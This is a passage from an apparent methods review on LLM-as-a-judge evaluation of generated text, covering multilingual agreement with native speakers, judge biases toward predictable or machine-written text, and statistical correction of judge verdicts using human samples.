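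The judges' direct scores are more worrying. For correctness of language, the judges scored a fine-tuned version of the smallest GPT-2 at 2.66 and YandexGPT at 2.56, while native speakers scored them at 2.33 and 3.82. The rank correlation between judge and human scores was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but only 0.16 for correctness of language, a correlation that wasn't statistically significant.

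*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) got much better results using GPT-5-mini as a judge. The model compared pairs of responses to harmless questions that sounded risky and picked the more helpful one. One native speaker per language judged about 100 of the same pairs. The kappa between the model and the native speaker was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

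Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- GPT-5-mini is probably a much stronger judge than the three small open models.
- Korean and Chinese have far more text online than Bashkir, so judges have had more chance to learn them.
- Yoon and colleagues asked about helpfulness. Some responses refused to answer or left out practical steps, which a judge can notice without a fine sense of the language. The Bashkir judges did worst on the criterion that most needs that sense.
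- A kappa for picking the winner and a correlation between scores measure different things, so 0.65 and 0.16 aren't on the same scale.

Because all of these changed at once, the two studies can't show how much the language matters. Having GPT-5-mini judge the Bashkir texts would separate the effect of the judge from that of the language.

The good result has limits. Each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 because it is based on about 100 pairs. Yoon and colleagues had only one annotator per language, so they couldn't measure how well two Korean speakers would agree. Success in Korean and Chinese also doesn't carry over to every widely spoken language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a case where an LLM judge had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

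### When one of the texts is human

Decoding methods differ largely in how predictable their text is, and language model judges may prefer predictable text for its own sake. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge tended to prefer text with lower perplexity, with a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4. Like the coherence score, a judge with this preference would wrongly favour cautious settings over human writing, which is less predictable. But predictability doesn't fully explain judges' preferences, since in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) they still favoured their own output over other text of similar perplexity.

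Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested a judge on creative writing. They took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. People and one open judge model scored every story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without knowing who wrote it. Here are five of the 11:

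| Dimension | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Human raters saw a significant difference only in authenticity and elaboration, where they preferred the machine stories. The language model judge significantly preferred the machine stories on all 11 dimensions. It gave every machine story full marks on six dimensions, so it couldn't have ranked the five models on those. The judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose, even for surprise and originality. Human scores showed the same tendency only weakly, with correlations no stronger than −0.23.

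The test used one judge and default sampling settings, and the human and machine stories were written for different prompts. Still, a researcher with only the judge's scores would have concluded that machines write more creative stories than people, although the human ratings show no clear difference.

Similarly, *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language-model judges preferred machine summaries more strongly the fewer words they shared with the human ones. In open-ended generation, machine continuations rarely share many words with the human ones, so this bias could be large.

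Judges may also have seen the human text before. Prefixes often come from Wikipedia articles and old Reddit stories, which are probably in the training data of most judges. A memorized text is very predictable to the judge, which might even recognize it as the original. Memorization would favour the human text, while a bias toward machine style works against it, so the net effect is hard to guess. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the judge's verdicts on documents from before and after its training cutoff, or avoid it by using only new documents, as *TuringAdvice* did.

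Several recent papers on decoding nevertheless rely on language-model judges for their results on creative or open-ended writing. Ahmed and Singh report judge win rates, and *Top-H Decoding* used GPT-4o to judge responses to three story prompts. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) ran each method three times and reports confidence intervals that favour its new method over three rivals, including top-H. Repeated runs reduce random error, but they don't remove any consistent bias the judge has towards one method's style.

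### Combining a judge with a human sample

A judge can make a human sample go further, provided that researchers measure its errors:

1. Fix the judge, prompt and rubric before seeing any results. When Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, the same judge came first under all of them in only four of 35 combinations of language and criterion.
2. Choose a judge from a different model family. Show both texts side by side in both orders, allow ties, and make the lengths similar. Remove formatting too, since four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* liked Markdown more than people did, in a small test.
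3. In each language, have at least two people judge a random sample of the same pairs. Include some damaged human texts as controls.
4. Report how often the judge agrees with people next to how often people agree with each other.
5. Use the human sample to correct the judge's result.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) illustrates the fourth step. On 100 samples, people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. But the second figure compares the judge with the combined human judgement, which is easier to match than one person's. Suppose that every rater, human or machine, independently gives the right answer 80% of the time on a two-way choice. Two people then agree 68% of the time, while the judge agrees with the majority of three people 74% of the time, although it is no more accurate than each of them. A fairer test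 measures how often the judge and an additional person each agree with the same majority.

Researchers need to repeat this check for each task. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one Qwen judge's scores had a rank correlation with human feedback of 0.33 for helpful chatbot answers but only 0.03 for code suggestions. They used about 80 human labels to combine judge questions with older metrics, which raised the correlation for product descriptions from 0.27 to 0.38. Researchers can't reuse the labels from tuning for the final test.

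For the last step, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = judge's share on all pairs − (judge's share on the sample − people's share on the sample)

Suppose a language model judge picks method A over method B in 62% of 2,000 pairs, with a margin of error of only 2.1 points. On a separate random sample of 200 pairs, the judge picks A in 63% and people pick A in 54%. The judge overstates A's share by 9 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

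The margin of error now depends on how often the judge and people disagree about pairs. If they disagree on 10% of the sample, the margin is 4.7 points, and matching that without a judge would take about 430 human verdicts. If they disagree on 25%, the margin is 7.1 points, slightly worse than using the 200 human verdicts alone. On untied pairs, GPT-5-mini disagreed with Yoon and colleagues' annotators 7% to 12% of the time, so a judge that good could roughly halve the number of human verdicts needed.

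*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a refinement of the method that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less accurate. It still needs human labels, at least 15 according to that paper. The correction may also differ between comparisons. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one correction across models when the judge's error rates differ between them, and the same applies to decoding methods. If a judge overrates predictable text, a correction from comparing two cautious methods won't fit a comparison between a cautious method and human writing, so each comparison in each language needs its own human sample.
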